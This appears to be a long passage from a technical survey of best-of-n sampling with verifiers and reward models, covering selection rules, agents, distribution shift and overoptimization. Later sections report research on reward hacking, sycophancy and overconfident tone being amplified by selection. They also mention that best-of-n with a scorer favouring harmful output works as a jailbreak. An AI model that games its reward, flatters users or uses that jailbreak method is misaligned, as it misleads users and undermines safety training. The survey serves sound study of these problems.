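Reward models trained on human preferences, described in the first section, are the usual choice when there is no single right answer, as with a summary or a letter. They take no more compute to run than other trained verifiers, though collecting the comparisons is expensive. They deserve less trust on questions of fact, because a person comparing two answers may prefer the clearer one without redoing the calculation, and the reward model learns from that choice.

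Scores from a reward model trained on pairs of answers also lack a fixed zero. Training uses only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for that prompt would not change the training loss. The model can rank eight candidates, but its scores do not directly show whether the best one is good. A verifier that estimates the probability of correctness can support a rule such as "return nothing below 0.5", provided its estimates are accurate.

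### Models that write a critique first

The most flexible verifier is a general language model that reads the task and the candidate, writes an assessment, and then gives a score. Developers can prompt an existing model to assess almost anything. But it may write thousands of tokens per candidate, and a plausible wrong solution can mislead it. It can also mark correct solutions as wrong, as *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports GPT-5 sometimes did when judging its own attempts.

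Prompted models also tend to give many candidates the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary prompted judge produced ties 27% of the time on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. To reduce ties, the paper averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose the judge puts 60% probability on a score of 4 and 40% on a 5 for one candidate, and 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3 for another. An ordinary judge would give both a 4, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

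The researchers tested this on pairs of one successful and one failed attempt at the same task. With a 20-level scale, the verifier scored the successful attempt higher in 77.5% of pairs. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. If errors had been independent across evaluations, a majority vote of 16 would have been right more than 95% of the time, so the verifier must misjudge many of the same pairs each time. Repeating the evaluation removes random noise but does not correct these shared errors.

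Making the critique concrete may help more. The verifier in *SWE-World* (2026) predicts a detailed test report for each proposed bug fix before judging it. With eight candidates per bug, it raised the solve rate from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two verifiers that output only a score reached 59.4% and 59.6%. The three verifiers also differ in their training, and one is much smaller, so the report may not account for the whole difference.

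### How well current verifiers work

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, compared several kinds of verifier on the same sets of candidates. Their own is a small model that checks each solution twice, once forward from the premises and once backward from the conclusion to the conditions of the problem. It can run Python to check calculations. Its score is the probability it gives to the word "True" in its final verdict. These are some of the results with 128 candidates per problem:

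| Verifier | Kind | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Verifier, 4B | Trained critique with tools | 79.0% | 93.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | Prompted critique | 72.4% | 92.2% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Step scores | 70.2% | 95.4% | 46.7% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Step scores | 31.0% | 57.5% | 23.3% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Preference reward model | 55.4% | 91.5% | 40.0% |

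Verifiers of the same kind can differ in quality. One step-scoring model leads on GSM8K, while another is last on all three tests and got worse on MATH500 as the number of candidates rose from 32 to 128. Larger verifiers aren't always better either. The preference model has more than ten times as many parameters as the two 4B models but scores lower than both on MATH500. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the new verifier leads the best step-scoring model by two problems.

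On MATH500, the verifier beats Qwen3-4B, the model the researchers started from, by 6.6 points. This comparison is more informative than the one they highlight, a 25.2-point lead over a preference reward model. The verifier uses an average of 8,349 tokens to check one solution, compared with 2,560 for Qwen3-4B, so checking 128 candidates takes over a million tokens per problem.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* takes a different approach. It trains a second model to reconstruct the generator's reasoning from the question and the answer. To score a candidate, the system measures how probable this model finds the candidate's reasoning, given its answer. This is the verifier from the first section that made 3.1% selection errors on Countdown, against 24.7% for majority voting. Separating the prompts by whether right answers were in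 the minority shows where the gain came from:

| Prompts | Inverse-reasoning verifier | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, right answers in the minority | 92.9% | 38.8% |
| Countdown, right answers in the majority | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| GSM8K, right answers in the minority | 38.3% | 19.3% |
| GSM8K, right answers in the majority | 92.7% | 99.7% |

On GSM8K overall, the verifier chose correctly 76.5% of the time and voting 75.4%. That difference is within the noise, so the case for using a trained verifier on school mathematics is still weak. The verifier's impressive result was on Countdown, where each answer is a whole arithmetic expression and gives the inverse model much more information than GSM8K's single number. But Countdown doesn't need a trained verifier, because a few lines of code could evaluate the expression and check it with certainty. Even choosing the candidate with the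 shortest reasoning got 86.9% on Countdown, well ahead of voting.

Sometimes a system can check only parts of an answer. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about medical images, where a verifier may be able to confirm that a picture is an MRI scan but not that the diagnosis is right. The system breaks 16 candidates into shared claims and records which candidates assert or deny each one. Checking one claim can then raise the scores of some candidates and lower the scores of others. In an ideal case with 64 candidates, one for each combination of six yes-or-no claims, six checks identify the right candidate, while checking whole candidates takes 60 checks to succeed more than 95% of the time.

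Across four sets of questions, the method scored only 0.26 to 0.58 points higher than majority voting, and on two of the sets the difference could have been chance. The researchers also tuned the weight of each check on the same data they used for the final comparison, which may make the gains look larger than they are. The model's judgements of single claims barely separated right candidates from wrong ones, scoring between 0.50 and 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 means no ability to tell them apart. Many questions also had no right candidate to select. On one set, this was true of 706 of the 1,333 questions that voting got wrong.

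### Turning scores into a choice

Plain best-of-n returns the highest scorer, but other rules can use the same scores. Suppose seven candidates for a mathematics problem give three different final answers:

| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 4 | 1.10 |
| 42 | 0.80, 0.75 | 2 | 1.55 |
| 48 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |

**Highest score** returns 48. This rule can select a correct answer that appears only once, but it relies completely on the verifier's score for one candidate.

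**Majority vote** returns 40. It is hard to beat when the generator is usually right, as the inverse-reasoning results show. As n grows, it settles on the generator's most common answer, whether right or wrong. It also needs answers that can be matched automatically, so it works for numbers but not for essays. Two programs are rarely identical, so the version of voting for code described in *S\** groups programs by their outputs.

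**Score-weighted vote** adds up the scores for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total, here 42. This protects against a single unusually high score, but a very common wrong answer can still win because so many candidates give it. Cobbe and colleagues tried a related compromise in which only the top-ranked candidates vote. Letting the top 3 to 5 vote worked best with 100 candidates, and letting about the top 30 vote worked best with 3,200.

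**Filter then score** removes candidates that fail a quick, reliable check before the verifier ranks the rest. If the answer must be below 45, the filter removes 48 and the system returns 42. This order applies the most trustworthy evidence first. *CodeMonkeys* (2025) uses the same order for software bugs. Model-written tests narrow down the candidates, and then a model makes the final choice in a separate run.

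In a **pairwise tournament**, a model compares two candidates at a time. Direct comparison can reveal differences that separate scores miss, but when the judge makes mistakes, the format affects how often the right answer wins. Suppose one of eight candidates is right and the judge prefers it to a wrong one 78% of the time, independently in each comparison. In a three-round knockout, the right candidate wins 47% of the time. If the candidates instead come up in random order and each challenges the current winner, it wins only 39% of the time, because on average it must win more comparisons.

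Comparing every pair lets a candidate lose once and still win overall, but 20 candidates require 190 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues reduce this by first arranging the candidates in a random circle and comparing neighbours. Each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, so any bias towards one position cancels out on average. The system then compares every candidate with the few that did best. With three leaders, the total is 74 comparisons. For a programming olympiad, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) saves work by running the tournament between groups of programs.

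A model can also read all the candidates at once and choose one. In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, this worked best of the selection methods tested. It takes only one call to the model, but all the candidates must fit in the model's context window.

To compare rules fairly, a developer needs a reliable estimate of selected accuracy. For rules that return the highest scorer, Hosseini and colleagues give a formula like the one for coverage. It sorts N scored candidates from best to worst and works out, over all possible sets of k, how often the top scorer is right:

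best-of-k = Σ C(N − i − 1, k − 1)·αᵢ / C(N, k)

The sum runs from i = 0 to N − k, and αᵢ is 1 if the candidate with i others ranked above it is right and 0 otherwise. The formula assumes no ties. If four candidates, ranked from highest score to lowest, are wrong, right, right and wrong, then best-of-2 accuracy is 3/6 = 50%. Coverage for two draws from the same four is 83%, so accuracy with this verifier is 33 points below coverage.

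### Choosing for agents

An agent's attempt may run to dozens of commands with their results, so it is much harder to judge than a short answer. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that methods designed for short outputs do not carry over to these long mixtures of actions, errors and partial progress. They have a model condense each attempt into a structured summary and compare the summaries in small groups, with the winners advancing until one attempt remains. A further stage goes beyond best-of-n by starting new attempts from the summaries of old ones. Together the two stages raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on Terminal-Bench from 46.9% to 59.1%, but this result does not separate the effect of selection from that of the new attempts.

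More attempts can also make a weak verifier's choice worse. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tested verifiers on 500 software bugs with attempts from one large model. When the number of attempts went from four to eight, the accuracy of one verifier's choices fell from 60.4% to 58.4%, a loss of ten bugs. The accuracy of the paper's own method rose from 64.4% to 65.2%, a gain of four.

Choosing among whole attempts also requires n separate copies of the environment, because each attempt changes files or settings. A company can set these up for a benchmark, but an agent working on someone's laptop has only that one environment. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) avoids the need for copies by having a model simulate what each action would do. The agent rehearses several attempts in the simulation, leaving the real environment unchanged, and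 the simulator scores the predicted outcomes. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 52.3% with one rehearsal to 65.3% with 16.

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, instead select at every turn. The generator proposes four or eight next actions, a second model picks one, and the agent carries out only that action. This needs just one environment. The researchers ran each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks four times, with these average results across two selector models:

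| Generator | No selection | 4 actions per turn | 8 actions per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

The agents needed 40% to 50% fewer turns, partly because the selector avoided repeating failed commands and favored actions that edited or tested something. But they used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens. Both selectors were stronger than the generators, and alone they solve about 82% and 88% of such tasks, more than any combination in the table. Someone with access to the selector might therefore do better to use it alone. The study did not test a selector weaker than the generator, so it does not show whether a cheap model could guide an expensive one.

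Whether sampling whole attempts or selecting at each turn has more potential depends on the length of the task. Suppose every turn carries a 3% risk of a fatal mistake, and selection at each turn cuts the risk to 1.5%. On a task of 30 turns, a single attempt succeeds 40% of the time, turn-level selection raises this to 64%, and at least one of eight whole attempts succeeds 98% of the time. On a task of 200 turns, at least one of eight whole attempts succeeds less than 2% of the time, while turn-level selection succeeds about 5% of the time. Sampling whole attempts therefore offers more on short tasks, if the verifier can recognize a successful one. On very long tasks, turn-level selection helps more because almost every whole attempt contains a fatal mistake.

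## How selection changes the answer a user receives

Best-of-n sampling changes how often users see each possible answer without changing the model. The returned answer is drawn from a new distribution that depends on the model, the verifier and n.

### The probability of each answer

Take one prompt and one possible answer, y. Let F be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than y, and F⁻ the share that score strictly lower, counting each answer as often as the model writes it. If no other answer has the same score, the model writes y with probability F − F⁻. Beirami and colleagues work out how often best-of-n returns it:

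1. One candidate scores no higher than y with probability F, so all n do with probability Fⁿ.
2. One candidate scores strictly lower than y with probability F⁻, so all n do with probability (F⁻)ⁿ.
3. The system returns y when no candidate beats it and at least one candidate is y itself. That means taking Fⁿ and subtracting the cases in which every candidate scores lower:

probability of returning y = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

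When n = 1, the formula reduces to F − F⁻, the model's own probability of giving the answer. If several answers share a score, the formula gives their combined probability.

One of the paper's examples is a model with only three possible answers. It writes the worst 30% of the time, the middle one 60% and the best 10%. The formula gives:

| Answer, as the verifier ranks it | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
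|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 30% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Middle | 60% | 64.8% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| Best | 10% | 34.4% | 81.5% | 99.9% |

The middle answer becomes slightly more common with four candidates, mostly replacing the worst answer. It almost disappears with 64 candidates, because the best answer is nearly always among them and scores higher.

Real prompts usually allow a huge number of answers, each very unlikely. If an answer scores higher than a share u of everything the model might write, selection multiplies its probability by about n·uⁿ⁻¹. With 16 candidates, an answer at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, one at the 83rd percentile stays about as likely as before, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Selection can't make any answer more than n times as likely, and it can't produce an answer that the model never writes.

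### How far the distribution moves

Researchers usually describe the overall change with two numbers. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the model's own. For each answer, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made it, then average over the answers that the system returns. The result is in units called nats, and 0 means no change. The win rate is how often the verifier scores a best-of-n answer above a fresh single sample from the same model, counting a tie as half a win. Beirami and colleagues prove a limit for each:

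KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

win rate ≤ n/(n + 1)

The win-rate limit follows from considering n + 1 answers from the model, where the best-of-n system gets n of them and the remaining one is the single sample. Each answer is equally likely to be the best, so without ties the system has the best one with probability n/(n + 1).

The KL limit is the average logarithm of the multiplier n·uⁿ⁻¹ over returned answers. That logarithm is log n + (n − 1)·log u, and the average of log u over returned answers is −1/n, so the limit is log n − (n − 1)/n.

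Beirami and colleagues use the coin-flip model from the first section to show that the KL formula isn't exact, though many earlier papers, including the 2020 work on summaries by Stiennon and colleagues, treated it as exact. The model gives a right or a wrong answer with equal probability. If the verifier prefers the right answer, best-of-n returns it with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. This is always less than twice the original probability, so the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

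| n | KL limit (nats) | KL, coin-flip model | Win-rate limit | Win rate, coin-flip model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 80% | 72% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 94% | 75% |

The win rate in the coin-flip model stops at 75% because the single sample is also right half the time, and those cases are ties.

Both limits are close to the true values when scores don't tie and the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the true KL divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ below its limit, and the true win rate is at most (n − 1)δ/2 below its limit. For a paragraph of text, δ is usually so small that these gaps don't matter. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", the model gives the same few answers repeatedly, and once the top-ranked one has appeared, further draws don't change the result. On such prompts, the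 researchers found that the KL formula was already well above the true value at about 20 candidates. Both true values also fall below their limits when the verifier often gives equal scores.

Discarding the lowest-scoring 84% of a model's answers and drawing from the rest moves the distribution by 1.84 nats, as far as best-of-16 does. A system could do this by drawing until an answer passes a fixed score, which would take a little over six draws on average. Its answers would beat a single sample 92% of the time, compared with 94% for best-of-16. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n gets a better win rate for a given KL divergence, while the fixed threshold gets more reward for a given amount of computation. Setting the threshold requires knowing in advance what counts as a good score for that prompt.

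KL divergence measures how far selection shifts the distribution of answers, and developers like it to be small because they take that as a sign that the model keeps its other abilities. It doesn't measure whether the answers improve, so a system that always returned the lowest-scoring answer would have the same KL divergence as one that always returned the highest. The win rate has a similar weakness because the verifier's scores decide which answer wins. A verifier that ranked answers by their number of commas would also give best-of-16 a win rate of nearly 94%, as long as ties were rare. In the WebGPT experiments described earlier, the highest possible win rate for best-of-64 by the reward model's ranking is 98.5%, but people preferred those answers to single samples only 68% of the time.

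### More consistent, by the verifier's standard

A best-of-n system usually looks steadier than the model behind it. If scores never tie, the position of the returned answer in the verifier's ranking of everything the model might write follows a simple pattern:

| n | Average position | Standard deviation | 95% of returned answers rank above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
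| 16 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.83 |

Answers are ranked on a scale from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. With n candidates, the standard deviation of the selected answer's rank, a measure of spread, is the square root of n/((n + 1)²(n + 2)). With one sample, a user may get anything from the model's worst answer to its best. With 16 candidates, 19 out of 20 selected answers come from the top 17%.

Best-of-n sampling makes the scores of the chosen answers more consistent, but it makes other qualities more consistent only to the extent that they correlate with the score. Suppose scores and accuracy both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. Choosing the best of 16 answers then reduces the spread of scores by about 46% but the spread of accuracy by only 9%. Average accuracy rises, but accuracy still varies almost as much from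 answer to answer as it would without selection. If the verifier's scores depend mostly on clear writing, a user could reasonably mistake a run of equally clear answers for equally accurate ones.

A narrower range of scores does not always mean fewer different answers. Suppose a model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a cleverer one 10% of the time, and the verifier scores the clever one higher. With one sample each, two users who ask the same question get matching answers 82% of the time. With seven candidates each, the system returns the clever answer about half the time, so their answers match only 50% of the time. As n grows further, nearly everyone gets the clever answer.

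*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) measured variety across a whole set of prompts by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. For one Llama model tested with two kinds of watermark, best-of-2 raised this ratio slightly, from 0.1000 to 0.1034 with one and from 0.1025 to 0.1056 with the other. This is weak evidence about larger systems, because two candidates allow very little selection and the ratio does not measure whether answers become more alike in their opinions or structure.

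### Outputs the model rarely writes

Selection can have its largest effects on things the model seldom does. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain some unusual output, such as a dangerous instruction or a correction to a mistake in the question. How often users see it depends almost entirely on the verifier:

| Where the verifier ranks these answers | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
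| Below all others | 1 in 100 million | almost never | almost never |
| In the exact middle | 0.5% | 0.0005% | almost never |
| Anywhere, as if the output made no difference | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| At the 90th percentile | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.06% |
| Above all others | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

If each of 16 candidates has a 1% chance of being a bottom-ranked output, the system returns such an output only when all 16 are bottom-ranked, which has a probability of 0.01¹⁶. A top-ranked output with the same 1% chance needs to appear only once, so the coverage formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 14.9%.

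An output that appears in 1% of candidates stays at 1% after selection if the verifier gives it high and low scores as often as it gives them to other answers. If the verifier always gives the output a mediocre score, selection removes it almost completely, because with 16 candidates another one nearly always scores higher. This could happen to a cautious answer that is never the worst or the best of the set.

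Real verifiers also miss some bad answers. Suppose the 1% is harmful, and the verifier puts 90% of the harmful answers at the bottom but scores the other 10% like ordinary answers. Users then see harmful answers about 0.1% of the time, and drawing more candidates does not reduce that further. If the missed answers instead score above everything else, perhaps because they are unusually detailed, the rate is 0.4% with four candidates and 1.6% with 16. With 16 candidates, the system therefore returns more harmful answers than the model would without a verifier, even though the verifier catches 90% of them. For a safety filter, how highly the missed harmful answers score matters as much as how many are missed.

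Attackers can use the same effect deliberately. Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n with a scoring rule that favors harmful output is an effective way to jailbreak a model, meaning to get output that its developers trained it to avoid. When a system filters its answers well, the answers it returns are poor evidence of how often its generator produces unwanted output. The discarded candidates can help to show how often this happens.

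Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a formula that covers any trait, rare or common. Let g measure the trait, for instance 1 if an answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't, or the number of words. Let U be the answer's position in the verifier's ranking, from 0 to 1. Then

average of g after selection − average of g before = n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to have larger values of Uⁿ⁻¹, and zero if the trait is unrelated to the score. As n grows, Uⁿ⁻¹ becomes tiny except near the top of the ranking, so the result depends increasingly on the highest-scoring answers. A verifier can therefore penalize a trait on average and still make it more common in the selected answers at large n, as in the example of the missed harmful answers.

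### Length

The preference for long answers is the easiest of these to measure. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) measured it directly in best-of-n outputs, drawing eight answers per prompt and selecting one with either an ordinary reward model or one trained to keep length from affecting its scores. GPT-4 then compared the selected answers with ordinary answers from the same generator. The adjusted win rate corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

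| Generator | Reward model | Average length | Win rate | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 756 characters | 65.8% | 62.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | Trained to ignore length | 534 characters | 67.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 638 characters | 73.8% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to ignore length | 543 characters | 76.4% | 72.6% |

For Gemma, changing only the reward model made the average answer 42% longer, but GPT-4 rated the shorter answers better. In 58% of the pairs used to test the reward models, people had chosen the longer answer. The ordinary Gemma reward model matched people's choices in 80.9% of those pairs, but did worse than guessing when people had chosen the shorter answer, matching only 47.6% of their choices.

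Other reward models show a milder effect. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on a synthetic training dataset, analysed 5,000 prompts with five candidates each. The chosen answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The longest candidate won on 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. Some of that preference may be reasonable, since a fuller answer is sometimes better.

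Some recent reward models slightly favor shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. They drew 64 answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between score and length within each set. On general instructions, the correlation was +0.17 for the older model and ranged from −0.06 to +0.13 for the newer ones. If scores and lengths roughly follow bell curves, best-of-64 shifts the average length by about 2.3 standard deviations times the correlation. The older model's choices would then be about 0.4 standard deviations longer than average, and one newer model's choices would be slightly shorter than average.

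In a separate test on school mathematics, several of the newer models penalized long-winded correct solutions and sometimes ranked short wrong ones above them. Their developers had trained them on data meant to remove a bias toward long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. The older model's bias toward long answers also reduced accuracy. When Fein and colleagues removed the part of its internal signal that tracked length, its best-of-64 accuracy on school mathematics rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The same change made almost no difference for the four newer models.

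A correction for length bias can appear to work across prompts and still fail in best-of-n, which compares only answers to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested a published method that adjusts scores for length. Over all prompts together, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within each prompt, however, all four newer reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher on general instructions, and all five tended to score longer ones higher in mathematics. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 3.6 points for one model. The combined figure mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt, so testing a reward model for best-of-n requires calculating the correlation separately for each prompt.

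Lamparth and colleagues also found that penalizing length can make a model sound more confident while it becomes less accurate. When they trained a small model by reinforcement learning with a length penalty, its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The effect might be weaker in best-of-n, which only chooses among answers the model already writes, but a developer who adds a length penalty should check how confident the selected answers sound too.

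### Confident tone

Fein and colleagues tested whether five reward models score confident wording higher by comparing answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with direct statements of the same answer. All five models scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong answer. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong answer was direct, the models' accuracy in picking the correct one fell by an average of 22.6%.

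These tests used prepared answers, so they don't show how often a best-of-n system would return an overconfident one. The formula for rare outputs gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose a model is uncertain and hedges in 80% of its answers, and the verifier always ranks a direct answer above a hedged one. With 16 candidates, the user sees a hedged answer only when all 16 are hedged, which happens 2.8% of the time. Selection therefore usually removes useful information about the model's uncertainty. The effect should be smaller in practice, because reward models also respond to content.

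Selection can similarly favour answers with vague language or jargon. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) added one such feature at a time to answers and compared the choices of reward models with those of people. The reward models differed from people most on vagueness and jargon, and least on structure, such as the use of lists, where the difference was about 15%.

Reward models may favour the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues found that scores rose or fell slightly with how closely an answer resembled a given language model's usual output. The average correlation was about 0.1, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This matters most when a system pools candidates from several language models, because one model's answers may then be chosen partly for their style.

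### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. Shapira and colleagues tested how best-of-n affects it, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

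They then ran best-of-n with an ordinary model. As n grew, the system agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less often on the others. The effect of best-of-n on sycophancy therefore depends on the prompt, and an average over all prompts could hide a serious problem on a third of them.

Fein and colleagues looked only at questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. One of the newer models did so 58% of the time, so the problem is not limited to older ones. This tendency is also harder to remove than a preference for length, because the kind of correction that worked for length could not reduce agreement with wrong users without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

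Human preferences may explain only part of the bias toward sycophantic answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found, in three collections of human comparisons, that people chose the more validating answer somewhat more often, but with many ties. Their preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, language models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with only about 50% for people. A prompted judge can thus add a preference that its users don't have, which best-of-n would then amplify.

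### Refusals

A model may, by chance, refuse a borderline request in some candidates and answer it fully in others. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested how five reward models and GPT-4o scored five kinds of response: full compliance, a bare refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a change of subject, and partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details. On requests that looked harmful, two reward models ranked full compliance highest whatever reason the user gave, while others ranked it lower. When the user stated a malicious purpose for a harmless-looking request, most of the reward models switched from favouring some form of help to favouring refusal.

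If a generator refuses in 10% of its answers, a best-of-16 system would refuse 81% of the time if its verifier ranked refusals first, and almost never if the verifier ranked them last. Replacing the verifier could therefore change a product's safety behaviour more than retraining the generator would, and a safety test that used single samples from the generator would not detect the change.

The researchers also asked 480 people in the United States to rate the responses. Among the alternatives to full help, these people liked partial compliance best, but the reward models often ranked it lowest. The researchers scored prepared responses and did not run best-of-n, but a response type that consistently ranks low is unlikely to be chosen from 16 candidates. The nine language models they tested also rarely gave partial compliance, so a developer who wants it would probably have to change both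 the generator and the verifier.

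## When more candidates make the answer worse

A larger set of candidates is more likely to contain an excellent answer, but also more likely to contain a bad answer that the verifier scores far too highly. When the second effect outweighs the first, adding candidates keeps raising the score of the returned answer while lowering its quality. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The decline beyond 400 candidates in Cobbe and colleagues' mathematics experiments is probably an early example of overoptimization.

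### Why random error is not enough

Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and random error, which are independent and each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest scorer among 16 candidates then scores about 2.5 above average, and half of that, 1.25, is real quality. The highest scorer among 1,000 scores about 4.6 above average, of which 2.3 is real. The gain in score is twice the gain in quality, but quality still improves as candidates are added.

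Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove more generally that when quality and error follow bell curves, the real share of the gain is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. For quality to fall, something else has to go wrong specifically among the highest-scoring answers. The reward model may have learned a rule that holds only for ordinary answers. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps, and a larger n makes extremely long answers more likely to appear among the candidates.

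### The founding experiment

Measuring this effect would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of the pairs for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters then wrote the candidates, a proxy chose one, and the gold model scored the choice.

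As n grew, the average gold score rose and then fell. The researchers found that a simple curve described it:

gain in true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, computed with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n from the previous section. The gain is relative to a single sample, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant α sets how fast answers improve at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces the gain. The gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.

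With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| Candidates | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Sixteen candidates give 90% of the best possible gain, and 60,000 do about as well as four. The best number of candidates is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.16 moves the peak from 147 candidates to about 1,400, but raises the gain there only from 0.8 to 1.0.

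The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. As proxy size increased, β fell smoothly, and the true reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

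When the researchers replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a better one of 6 billion parameters, selection improved the answers less, but the gold score still peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so a large n was no safer. They tried only those two sizes.

The gold model also makes mistakes. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the proxy chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, it chose a sentence about tornadoes, and the proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer, "A sponge". The experiment therefore measures how far a small reward model departs from a larger one of the same kind. It doesn't detect errors the two share, so overoptimization could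 be worse when measured by human judgement.

### How much the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats the true quality of each possible answer as a separate draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons mentions at most 2M different answers, and in this model it reveals nothing about the others. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. If a share q of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, and selection may move the distribution by a KL divergence of K, then

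gain in true reward ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2qM)))

Drawing more candidates raises K. Once K passes the second term, the comparisons contain no more useful information, and further selection can only waste effort or make the answer worse. A well-designed set of comparisons provably gets close to this limit. Since K is about log n − 1 for best-of-n, the useful number of candidates should grow at a rate between the square root of M and M.

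Their experiment resembled the one from 2022 but used newer and larger models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates each. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any n.

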